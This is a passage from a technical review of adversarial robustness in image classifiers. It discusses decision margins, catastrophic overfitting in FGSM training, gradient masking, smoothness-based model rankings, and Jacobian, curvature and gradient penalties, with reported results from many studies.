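*Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) describes "margin overestimation", in which the boundary moves so far from the training images that test accuracy falls, though training accuracy may not change. In *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) trained networks with larger and larger budgets and found that robust accuracy rose by less each time, while accuracy on unaltered images kept falling. They attribute this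 to using the same budget for every image, which is too large for images near the boundary.

Choosing a separate perturbation size for each image is not enough by itself, however. MMA training (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) adapts the size to each image's margin. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Xu and colleagues, it was less accurate than ordinary adversarial training both on unaltered images (83.2% against 85.7%) and under AutoAttack at 8/255 (44.0% against 53.2%).

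### How individual margins change during training

Standard training tends to increase the smallest margin while reducing the average, according to *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Liang and colleagues describe a milder and later decline in the average under adversarial training. Neither trend reveals what happens to individual images, so Xu and colleagues derived a formula for how fast each image's margin changes:

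speed = ∇_θφ(x̂)·θ′ / ‖∇_xφ(x̂)‖q

Here φ is the logit margin, x̂ is the closest boundary point and θ′ is the rate of change of the weights. The numerator is the rate at which training raises the logit margin at x̂, and dividing it by the slope there gives the boundary's speed. A positive speed means the boundary is moving away from the image.

They applied the formula to one step of adversarial training on a batch of CIFAR-10 images, starting from two partially trained ResNet-18 networks, one from standard training with 0% robust accuracy and one from adversarial training with 42%. Among correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the images in the first network and 29.4% in the second. The step thus reduced the margins of many vulnerable images even though it used attacked versions of those same images for training.

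This conflict could reduce accuracy if moving the boundary away from one image eventually pushes it past another. But a single step cannot show whether the same images keep losing margin, and the published speeds are normalised, so the size of the losses is unknown.

Xu and colleagues' method, DyART, prioritizes increasing the smallest margins. Among images within 4/255 of the first network's decision boundary, it reduced the share losing margin from 29.2% to 15.3%. After full training, the larger Wide ResNet had a robust accuracy of 54.7% at 8/255 with DyART, compared with 53.2% with adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same, at 85.6% and 85.7% respectively. The conflict therefore seems to limit robustness slightly, but there is little evidence that it causes much of the loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

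### A larger score gap or a smaller slope?

To first order, the input margin is the logit margin divided by the slope. Adversarially trained networks have smaller logit margins than standard networks (see the section on input gradients) but larger input margins, so adversarial training must reduce the slope by a larger factor than it reduces the logit margin.

Liu and Chan's estimates show how much more the gradient gap falls than the logit gap. They divide the logit gap by the gradient gap, so their table provides the matched comparison that the section on input gradients described as missing, though only for two small networks. On CIFAR-10, the ratio rises by a factor of 3.0 to 4.5. If the logit gap fell to a fifth of its size, the gradient gap would have to fall by a factor of 15 to 22. The 16-fold fall in Yang and colleagues' local Lipschitz estimate is within this range, although it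 comes from a different network and a different measure of slope. Liu and Chan do not list the two gaps separately, so the size of each change remains uncertain. Both changes, unlike the ratio, would also depend on output scale.

Logit margins still matter when the slope is similar. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) attribute the weakness of some adversarial training methods under AutoAttack to small logit margins. These methods give extra weight to images considered important, but do not increase those images' logit margins. However, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that a classifier can have both an arbitrarily large logit margin at a point and an arbitrarily large local Lipschitz constant around it. Their theorem does not imply that the point is close to a boundary, as the earlier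 example of 10 + sin(1000x) shows.

In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 to increase the first-order margin estimate. Their best version had 49.26% accuracy at 8/255 against one of AutoAttack's two PGD variants, but only 0.13% against the full AutoAttack. The method treats the slope in the estimate as a constant when it updates the weights, so it increases the estimate by raising the logit gap. Larger logits can flatten the cross-entropy loss without moving the boundary, which probably explains why the PGD variant failed so often.

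DyART reached 33.24% accuracy against AutoAttack in the same study, although its accuracy on unaltered images was lower (72.81% compared with 83.60%). It calculates its updates from the logit margin at a point on or very near the boundary, where the margin is close to zero. Multiplying the logits by a constant barely changes the margin there, so DyART has to move the boundary itself.

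## Models and training runs in which smoothness does not track robustness

In most of the comparisons so far, the smoother network was also more robust. Exceptions included two CIFAR-10 networks with almost equal local Lipschitz estimates, one of which had twice the robust accuracy of the other. The mismatch between smoothness and robustness can be much larger when training uses a one-step attack, or when a network is steep in places where nobody measured its gradient.

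### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM needs only one gradient per image, so adversarial training with FGSM is much cheaper than with PGD. It often works well at first. Then, within a short stretch of training, accuracy under PGD can fall to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM rises. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded an example in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The collapse took place within one epoch, around epoch 23:

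| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment between nearby points | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM was nearly as effective despite needing less computation. Afterwards, FGSM rarely found a damaging perturbation, so the network was training on almost harmless images. This problem was not visible in the training loss.

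In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) repeated the experiment and saved the network every few dozen batches. The collapse took only about 75 batches. Over the 100 batches around it, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The FGSM and PGD perturbations had begun to point in different directions 200 to 300 batches earlier, so the change in the gradients came before the loss of robustness. Images with small logit margins tended to become vulnerable first. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, so that attack did not reveal the collapse.

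### When nearby gradients point in different directions

FGSM works well only if the loss is close to linear around the image. To measure this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compare the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random nearby point:

gradient alignment = E[ cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)) ]

Each entry of η is drawn at random between −ε and ε. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. It does not measure whether the gradient follows edges in the image, which is the gradient alignment with the image described in the first section. It also does not depend on the size of the gradient, so even a fragile linear classifier has a cosine of 1.

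The same collapse occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had become a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel-level noise. Its output on an unaltered image was mostly negative, so the ReLU activation set most of it to zero. Random noise within the budget pushed nearly half of its outputs above zero, and the filter then dominated the gradient. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its value before the collapse. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

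GradAlign adds a multiple of (1 − cosine) to the FGSM training loss. This penalty keeps the gradient's direction stable but does not push its size down. It preserved local linearity and prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget tested, up to 32/255, which is good evidence that losing local linearity is a necessary step in the collapse. Training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

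They also tested an older explanation, that FGSM perturbations lack variety because they always move every pixel by the full budget. They forced PGD to do the same during training, and the network still reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. Shortening the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 raised robust accuracy from 36.4% to 45.4% in runs they stopped early. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, so this result fits their explanation.

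Training can avoid the collapse without an explicit alignment penalty. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) dropped the alignment term from GradAlign and kept only the random noise on the images. In Pan's 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10, GradAlign reached 48.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and N-FGSM, which relies on noise, reached 47.8%. The best one-step method reached 50.5%, about the same as PGD training with averaged weights. Training with noise may well keep nearby gradients aligned as a side effect, so these results do not rule out alignment as the mechanism.

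### Causing the collapse by adding a feature

GradAlign does not explain why a network becomes so nonlinear in the first place. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the cause in the data. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class:

new image = x + β·v(y)

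Each pattern v(y) consists of +1s and −1s in broad patches, so β is the amount by which it changes each pixel value. They then trained networks with FGSM at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, which do not cause a collapse on the original images. The outcome depended on how β compared with the budget ε:

- If β was much smaller than ε, the network ignored the patterns and was about as robust as on the original data.
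- If β was much larger than ε, the patterns alone were enough for robust classification.
- If β was close to ε, robust accuracy collapsed to zero.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tested the networks on images without the patterns and on images with another class's pattern, to find out which features the networks used. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, a standard network relied only on the patterns, while a PGD-trained network combined them with the original image content. The FGSM-trained network also combined the two until about epoch 8, when its robustness collapsed, and from then on it relied only on the patterns.

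Curvature rose steeply in both adversarially trained networks before epoch 8. It then levelled off under PGD training but kept growing under FGSM training, ending up 100 times higher. In a control experiment, the researchers first removed the parts of each image that overlapped with the patterns, so the network no longer had to separate the two. Curvature stayed low and no run collapsed.

They infer that the network becomes more curved because it has to combine an easy feature with harder ones to be robust. They think this curvature causes FGSM to fail, which removes the pressure to be robust, and the network goes back to the easy feature. On this account, the features in the data cause the change in curvature that triggers the collapse. This is compatible with the GradAlign result, which concerns a later step. The early rise in curvature under PGD training also shows that a network can become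 more robust and more curved at the same time.

The evidence is weaker for unmodified images. On the original CIFAR-10, curvature follows a similar course, and removing high frequencies from the images prevents the collapse at one budget but not at a larger one:

| Training | Robust accuracy, original images | Robust accuracy, high frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 0.0% | 47.0% |
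| PGD, 8/255 | 50.6% | 49.7% |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 29.2% | 28.4% |

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They argue that FGSM perturbations start to contain a pattern specific to the correct class, and that the network learns to predict the label from it. One of their collapsed networks classified 76.6% of images correctly under FGSM and none under PGD or AutoAttack. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, however, found that after the collapse FGSM perturbations looked like meaningless noise and no longer matched the patterns the researchers had added. Both could be right, because a pattern that looks like noise to a person can still identify a class.

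To explain the collapse, Pan evaluated the network along a straight line from a running average of its weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value. The small change in loss explains why training does not undo the collapse, but not why the collapse starts. Pan attributes the start to random drift, but also reports that the drift has a consistent direction in plain FGSM training, which is the case in which the measurements were made.

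### Gradient masking

A network that has collapsed in this way is an example of gradient masking, in which gradients are a poor guide for attacks. According to Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, the gradient may be too small or too noisy, it may point in the wrong direction, or the curvature may be so uneven that gradient steps make little progress. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree.

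Goodfellow's counterexample shows that a small gradient at a point does not guarantee a stable output in the ball around it. The counterexample rounds every pixel value in an ordinary, fragile network's input to one of 256 levels. The rounding hardly changes the predictions, but it makes the output piecewise constant, with a gradient of zero almost everywhere. CLEVER, the method of Weng and colleagues that estimates a local Lipschitz constant from gradients at random points, would give an estimate of zero and so wrongly rate the network as extremely robust. An attacker could compute gradients without the rounding step and find nearly the same adversarial examples as in the original network.

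Goodfellow replaces each jump in the staircase with a steep ramp, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite. This answers the objection that CLEVER was never meant for functions without a finite Lipschitz constant. If the ramps take up a billionth of each step and CLEVER samples 500 points around a CIFAR-10 image, it tests about 1.5 million pixel values and has a 0.15% chance of landing on a ramp. Its estimate of the Lipschitz constant is therefore almost certainly zero, although the true value is enormous.

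*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that masking confined to a small region around the image is unlikely to mislead CLEVER, because CLEVER samples many points. CLEVER also uses logits, which do not flatten out as probabilities do when a network is very confident. Layers such as rounding remain a problem, according to the same paper, and need separate treatment.

Gradient masking can occur even when gradients are not small. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied an ImageNet network adversarially trained with a one-step attack. Its average gradient norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the standard version. But the cosine between its one-step and multi-step perturbations was only 0.02, down from 0.13. Perturbations computed on a different, standard network caused 36.3% error, while those computed on the network itself caused 26.6%. If the network's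 own gradients had been a good guide, the perturbations computed from them should have caused more error.

The classic example of gradient masking is defensive distillation, an early defence that trained a network on another network's softened predictions and made the trained network's gradients vanish numerically. Masking was also common among later defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the nine defences it examined from one conference relied on a form of it. Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data whose gradients came out as zero, like those of the overconfident CIFAR-10 model in the first section.

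### Ranking 38 models without attacking them

If smoothness tracked robustness closely, researchers could rank models by robustness without running attacks. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 38 models in four groups: classifiers attacked with L2 perturbations, classifiers attacked with L∞ perturbations, vision-language models used as classifiers, and large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in free text. Within each group, they used the ranking by accuracy under 50-step PGD as the reference.

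They then measured pairwise agreement, the share of model pairs that a score puts in the same order as the reference. A perfect ranking has an agreement of 100%, and random guessing averages 50%. The five large vision-language models form ten pairs, so a ranking that orders seven pairs correctly has an agreement of 70%.

CLEVER divides the logit margin by the estimated local Lipschitz constant, so it measures smoothness relative to the margin. The linearised score is the previous section's first-order estimate of the input margin. Wang and colleagues compare these with their own score, Structural Gradient Alignment, which depends mainly on where the gradient is and much less on its size. This score reduces the gradient to its signs, detects edges in the resulting map and in the image, and measures how well the two sets of edges match.

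Each score used ten random photographs of faces or of scenes, unrelated to the models' tasks. The three classification groups and two kinds of photograph give six conditions, and the table averages the results for the two kinds.

| Models | CLEVER | Linearised score | Structural score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 classifiers, L2 | 88.2% | 88.0% | 96.4% |
| 14 classifiers, L∞ | 82.3% | 75.7% | 87.0% |
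| 7 vision-language classifiers | 73.3% | 74.6% | 78.5% |
| Average of the six classification conditions | 81.3% | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| 5 large vision-language models | 43.0% | 59.2% | 73.1% |

For classification, all three scores are far better than chance, and the structural score leads CLEVER by 6 percentage points. Part of this lead may come from how the structural method is tuned. For each set of photographs, it picks, from 4,608 settings, the one that spreads the models' scores most widely. With settings fixed in advance on other models, it averages 84.6% on classification and falls behind CLEVER on the L∞ classifiers, 80.2% to 82.3%.

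The choice of models also limits what the ranking can show, because almost all of them are adversarially trained image networks. The L2 group has one standard network and twelve adversarially trained ones, which combine three architectures with four training budgets. A score can do well in this group by tracking how strongly each network was adversarially trained. The ranking therefore doesn't establish whether edge-aligned gradients would also indicate robustness in networks trained another way. Experiments that train for such alignment directly can address that question.

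Gradient structure does not always track robustness either. The vision-language classifier with the highest accuracy under PGD usually ranked only fifth of seven on the structural score. If it were also fifth in the reference order, agreement on the face photographs would rise from 80.1% to 97.0%.

### Shuffling the gradients

To test whether the location of the gradient matters, Wang and colleagues moved each pixel's gradient to a random position in the image, keeping its three colour values together and using the same shuffle for every model. This leaves every gradient norm unchanged. Average agreement fell from 83.7% to 62.1% over all eight conditions, and from 87.3% to 68.2% over the six classification conditions.

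The structural score therefore gets much of its information from how the gradient values are arranged. Some information remains after the shuffle, possibly because some of the settings discard gradient values below a fixed size, which lets magnitude affect the result. Magnitudes can also be informative on their own. CLEVER relies on them and reaches 81.3% on the same classification conditions, well above the shuffled structural score.

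### CLEVER on generative models

CLEVER's 43.0% on large vision-language models is worse than guessing. One possible reading is that smoothness has no connection with robustness in these models, but the way Wang and colleagues had to adapt the score is a more likely explanation. A model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes, so it has no runner-up class and no logit margin. They replaced the margin with

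10 − L, or zero if L is greater than 10

where L is the average loss per token on the answer the model itself gives. They describe this as a best-effort adaptation and do not claim that it measures the distance to a different answer.

A model usually assigns a high probability to its own answer, so L should be small. If L varied between 0.1 and 0.5, for example, the substitute margin would vary only between 9.5 and 9.9, and the ranking would depend almost entirely on the steepness of the loss. But a confident model can have a very flat loss and still be fragile, like the standard ResNet-50 described earlier. CLEVER normally avoids this problem by using logits, which the adapted version does not use. The linearised score uses the same substitute and also does much worse here than on classifiers.

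The small number of models makes the comparison even less certain. Four of the five models have accuracies between 85.3% and 91.1% under PGD, while the fifth, whose image encoder had no adversarial training, has 57.6%. A score that ranked the fifth model last and the others at random would average 70%, almost as much as the structural score's 73.1%. CLEVER probably did not consistently rank the fifth model last, because if it had, its average of 43.0% would mean it ordered nearly all the other pairs wrongly.

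CLEVER does better on the vision-language classifiers (73.3%), which have real class scores. Three of the image encoders appear in both groups, so the encoders alone are unlikely to explain CLEVER's failure on the generative models. A fairer test would give the generative models multiple-choice questions and compute CLEVER from the logits of the permitted answers.

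## Experiments that impose smoothness without adversarial examples

If smoothness is enough to make a network robust, training that penalises sensitivity around unaltered images should work about as well as adversarial training. It nearly does on ImageNet, where a network trained this way in 2024 came within five percentage points of an adversarially trained one. Small gradients account for most of the robustness, and low curvature contributes very little unless the gradients are small too.

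### Penalties on the Jacobian

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the Jacobian of the logits. They trained a network normally, then continued training with an extra term in the loss:

λ · √(sum over images of ‖J(x)‖²)

Here ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each training step needs one additional backward pass. Unlike a penalty on the loss gradient, this penalty can't be lowered just by making the network more confident. Shrinking all the logits would lower it, but the cross-entropy loss counteracts this because it falls as the gap between the correct class's logit and the others grows.

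They measured the average Jacobian norm of MNIST networks, both at the original images and at copies perturbed with DeepFool:

| Training | Original images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.140 | 0.188 |
| Adversarial | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.032 | 0.055 |
| Both | 0.030 | 0.055 |

Adversarial training left the norm at the original images unchanged and lowered it by about a quarter at the perturbed ones. The penalty lowered the norm at both by a factor of three to four. Jakubovitz and Giryes report that their method also resisted FGSM and DeepFool better than adversarial training did. This result is weak evidence by current standards, because many defences that withstood attacks of that period failed against later ones.

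In 2025, Xu and Sivaranjani tested a Jacobian penalty on MNIST again, this time with certified Lipschitz bounds. They trained two small networks, one with the penalty and one without, and both classified at least 98% of the test images correctly. At eight L2 radii from 1/256 to 1/2, the penalised network had a smaller average Lipschitz bound and failed less often under PGD. Gradient masking cannot explain the smaller bounds, because each bound holds for every point within the given radius of a sample. However, the bounds were computed around only 20 sample points, and the experiment did not include an adversarially trained network for comparison.

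### CURE, a penalty on curvature

CURE, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, penalises the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian H, which discourages strong curvature in every direction. Computing all the eigenvalues at every training step would be far too slow, so they simplified the penalty:

1. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z drawn from a standard normal distribution. This removes the need to find the eigenvalues themselves.
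2. The difference between two gradients approximates Hz, as in the measurements of curvature described earlier.
3. A single direction replaces the average over random ones. Only a few eigenvalues are large, and the gradient tends to point towards directions of high curvature, so z is the sign of the gradient, rescaled to length 1.

The resulting penalty is

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

where h is the distance between the two points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started from a normally trained network and fine-tuned it with this penalty for 20 epochs, raising h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. The penalty takes two backward passes per step, compared with about ten for adversarial training against a strong attack.

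CURE still uses perturbed images. Since z follows the sign of the gradient, x + hz is similar to a point produced by FGSM, although the penalty only compares gradients there and does not require a correct prediction. With h = 1.5, each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image moves by 1.5/√3072, or 0.027. The paper states that pixel values run from 0 to 255, which would make this change negligible. If h instead refers to values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the change is about 7/255, almost the largest change allowed in testing.

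The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| Network and test | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, under attack | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, unaltered images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, under attack | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE reached 83% of adversarial training's robust accuracy with the smaller network and 90% with the larger one. The adversarial training figures come from Mądry and colleagues, who trained their networks from scratch, so the comparison is not closely matched.

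A curvature penalty could produce gradient masking, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the Wide ResNet with further attacks. Raising the number of PGD steps to 40 or 100 lowered its accuracy only to 41.1%. They also used SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from the network's outputs instead of computing gradients. Accuracy under SPSA was 44.5%, so it was less effective than PGD, as expected without masking. In 2020 Croce and Hein measured 38.5% for this network with AutoAttack. The original PGD test had therefore overstated the network's robustness by 2.9 percentage points, but most of the robustness was real.

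### Does lower curvature drive the robustness?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the fall in curvature causes the gain in robustness and is not "a mere by-product" of adversarial training. They found that CURE gives a network nearly the same curvature profile as adversarial fine-tuning. Robust accuracy also rose as curvature fell during CURE fine-tuning.

This evidence is limited because CURE may change more than the curvature. The Hessian of the loss depends partly on the square of the logit slope, so a network can lower its Hessian by becoming less steep. The bounds in the same paper also improve when the gradient shrinks, so its theory allows smaller gradients to explain the result. Separating the effect of curvature from that of slope requires a network with low curvature and large gradients.

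Srinivas and colleagues built such networks in 2022. They proved that the normalised curvature of a network is at most a weighted sum over its layers, in which each layer's curvature is multiplied by the slopes of the layers up to and including it. Linear layers have no curvature of their own, so the method targets the activation functions and the slopes that magnify their curvature. In place of ReLU, it uses a "centred softplus":

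s(x) = (1/β) · log((1 + exp(βx)) / 2)

The activation function's normalised curvature is at most β. For large β the function is close to ReLU, and as β approaches zero it becomes the straight line x/2. Each layer learns its own β, and training penalises large values. The method also limits how much the linear and batch normalisation layers can stretch their inputs. In separate tests, changing only the activation or only the batch normalisation reduced curvature about as much as the full method.

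They compared these low-curvature networks with several alternatives, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training used three PGD steps and an L2 budget of 0.1.

| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, L2 0.1 | Accuracy, L2 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Softplus + weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4% | 38.0% | 16.2% |
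| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Low-curvature + gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

The low-curvature network has about a quarter of the standard network's normalised curvature, but its accuracy at a distance of 0.2 is only 1.6 percentage points higher. Softplus with weight decay, another way to reduce curvature, has almost no effect on robustness either. A penalty on the gradient norm, however, raises accuracy by 22 percentage points.

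The networks trained with CURE and with the gradient penalty have the same average gradient norm and almost the same robustness, although the CURE network has higher curvature. Most of CURE's robustness in this experiment therefore probably comes from smaller gradients. The original claim that low curvature drives the robustness is too strong.

Curvature matters once the gradients are small. Adding the low-curvature method to the gradient penalty raised accuracy at 0.2 from 38.1% to 42.7%, close to the 45.0% of adversarial training. Srinivas and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the output can change, which shows that a small gradient and low curvature together are sufficient for robustness. They also describe low curvature as necessary, but the bound does not rule out a robust network with high curvature.

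According to the second-order expansion from the theory section, the low-curvature network should be nearly as robust as the CURE network, but it is almost as fragile as the standard one. For a budget of 0.2, the expansion and the paper's average gradient and Hessian norms give a maximum rise in loss of about 125 for the standard network, 27 for the low-curvature one and 21 for CURE. Averages can hide large differences between images, but the more basic problem is probably that the Hessian at an image describes the loss only very close to that image.

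All these perturbations are small. The usual L∞ budget of 8/255 allows L2 distances up to nearly nine times the largest one in the table. The ranking does not depend on a weak attack. Under a targeted version of PGD from AutoAttack, the low-curvature network reached 23.7% accuracy, the gradient penalty 50.3%, CURE 50.1% and adversarial training 55.2%. CURE combined with a gradient penalty reached 60.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 1.3 percentage points lower than that of adversarial training. Adversarial training with a larger budget might also have increased robustness while lowering accuracy on unaltered images, so this result does not show that the penalties are better.

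### Penalising departures from linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised slope and curvature together. Their method measures how far the loss departs from its linear approximation anywhere within the budget:

γ = max over δ in S of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|

If δ* is the perturbation that gives this maximum, the training loss is

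L(x) + λγ + μ|g·δ*|

where λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. The formula follows from a simple inequality: no perturbation δ can change the loss by more than |g·δ| + γ. A small γ alone would permit a steep linear loss, which is easy to attack, so the last term is needed to control the slope.

Qin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet that reached 47% robust accuracy at 4/255, above the best published result at the time. Croce and Hein later tested the Qin group's CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack and measured 52.8%. When Yang and colleagues trained a network with a linearity penalty, it reached only 22.1%, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on the architecture and settings.

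This isolates the effect of smoothness less well than a penalty at the original image does, because finding γ requires a search much like an attack. The search maximizes the departure from linearity instead of the loss, but training still uses information from perturbed images.

### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues removed the search altogether. They trained on unaltered ImageNet photographs with the objective

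0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇L‖₁

where ε is 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 is the standard deviation by which the network's preprocessing divides pixel values, so ε/σ is the attack budget on the rescaled values. If both weights were 1, this would be exactly the first-order approximation to the adversarial training loss. The chosen weights put somewhat more emphasis on the gradient.

Training uses double backpropagation, which first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then computes how the norm of that gradient changes with the network's weights. This takes the equivalent of five passes through the network per batch, compared with two for standard training and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps.

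Both robust models started from a pretrained Swin-B, the smaller of the two vision transformers in the section on input gradients, and trained for 100 epochs. The last three columns give accuracy under AutoAttack at each budget:

| Training | Time per batch | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.75 s | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 1.85 s | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
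| Adversarial | 2.94 s | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation. Raising its weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 1.5 percentage points.

The evidence against gradient masking, an obvious concern for a method that makes gradients small, is much stronger here than it was for the early penalties. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, and doubling the number of steps in its other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Under 100-step PGD, the penalised model's accuracy was 54% against perturbations computed on the model itself and 63.6% against those computed on the adversarially trained model. If gradients were masked, the nonadaptive perturbations from the other model would be expected to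 be more effective. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew.

The network trained with the gradient penalty also avoided catastrophic overfitting throughout its 100 epochs. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the same architecture with FGSM, it collapsed after about 43 epochs. By epoch 57, it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but only 9.8% under 100-step PGD.

The method also works on CIFAR-10. A small ResNet trained with the penalty had 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 42.1% for adversarial training. It was more accurate on unaltered images, at 77.7% against 69.8%. The adversarial baseline is rather weak, though. Li and Spratling's ResNet-18, trained with ten PGD steps, reached 46.5% at its best checkpoint.

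### Why earlier gradient penalties seemed weak

Gradient penalties were an old idea by 2024, and most researchers considered them much worse than adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected the activation function was responsible. They took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced every ReLU with GELU or SiLU, which are smooth functions similar in shape to ReLU. The replacement ruined the network's accuracy, so they fine-tuned the network for three epochs and gave the ReLU version the same fine-tuning. They then trained one copy of each network with the gradient penalty and another with adversarial training, each for 50 epochs.

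| Training | Activation | Unaltered | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| Adversarial | GELU | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 percentage points with the gradient penalty and by only 1 point with adversarial training. With a smooth activation, the penalty came within 3 points of adversarial training.

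A single unit shows why ReLU causes trouble. Suppose that a unit computes σ(wx + b), where σ is the activation function, and that the next layer multiplies the result by v. The slope of the output with respect to the input x is

v · w · σ′(wx + b)

To reduce this slope, training could lower b until the unit switches off. But the derivative of the slope with respect to b is v · w · σ″(wx + b), which for ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink, so the gradient doesn't indicate that lowering b would help. Gradient descent can still shrink v and w, but this also weakens the unit on images where it is useful. With GELU, the second derivative is nonzero, so training can adjust b to move the unit's active region away from the data.

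The ReLU network failed to fit the training objective, reaching only 16.9% accuracy on unaltered images, so its low robustness is weak evidence about whether a smooth and accurate network would be robust. Many earlier experiments may have had a milder form of the same problem, with a penalty weak enough for the network to train but too weak to make it robust.

Activation functions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because CURE also requires derivatives of gradients and worked reasonably well on ordinary ResNets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the optimiser also mattered. The gradient norm changes drastically at the start of training, and performance crashed even in smooth networks if the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step size to each weight. Yang and colleagues' gradient-penalty network on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain. Training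 clearly produced a smooth and fairly accurate classifier, but it was only half as robust as a TRADES network with a similar Lipschitz estimate.

### How curved should an activation be?

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found that adversarially trained networks are most robust when their activation functions are moderately smooth, not as smooth as possible. They used a family of activation functions whose maximum second derivative they could set directly, and varied it up to 50. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three kinds of adversarial training, robust accuracy was highest when this maximum was between 4 and 10. Below that range, the activation is so close to a straight line that the network has trouble fitting the data.

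With one training method on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 had the following accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Activation | Maximum second derivative | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
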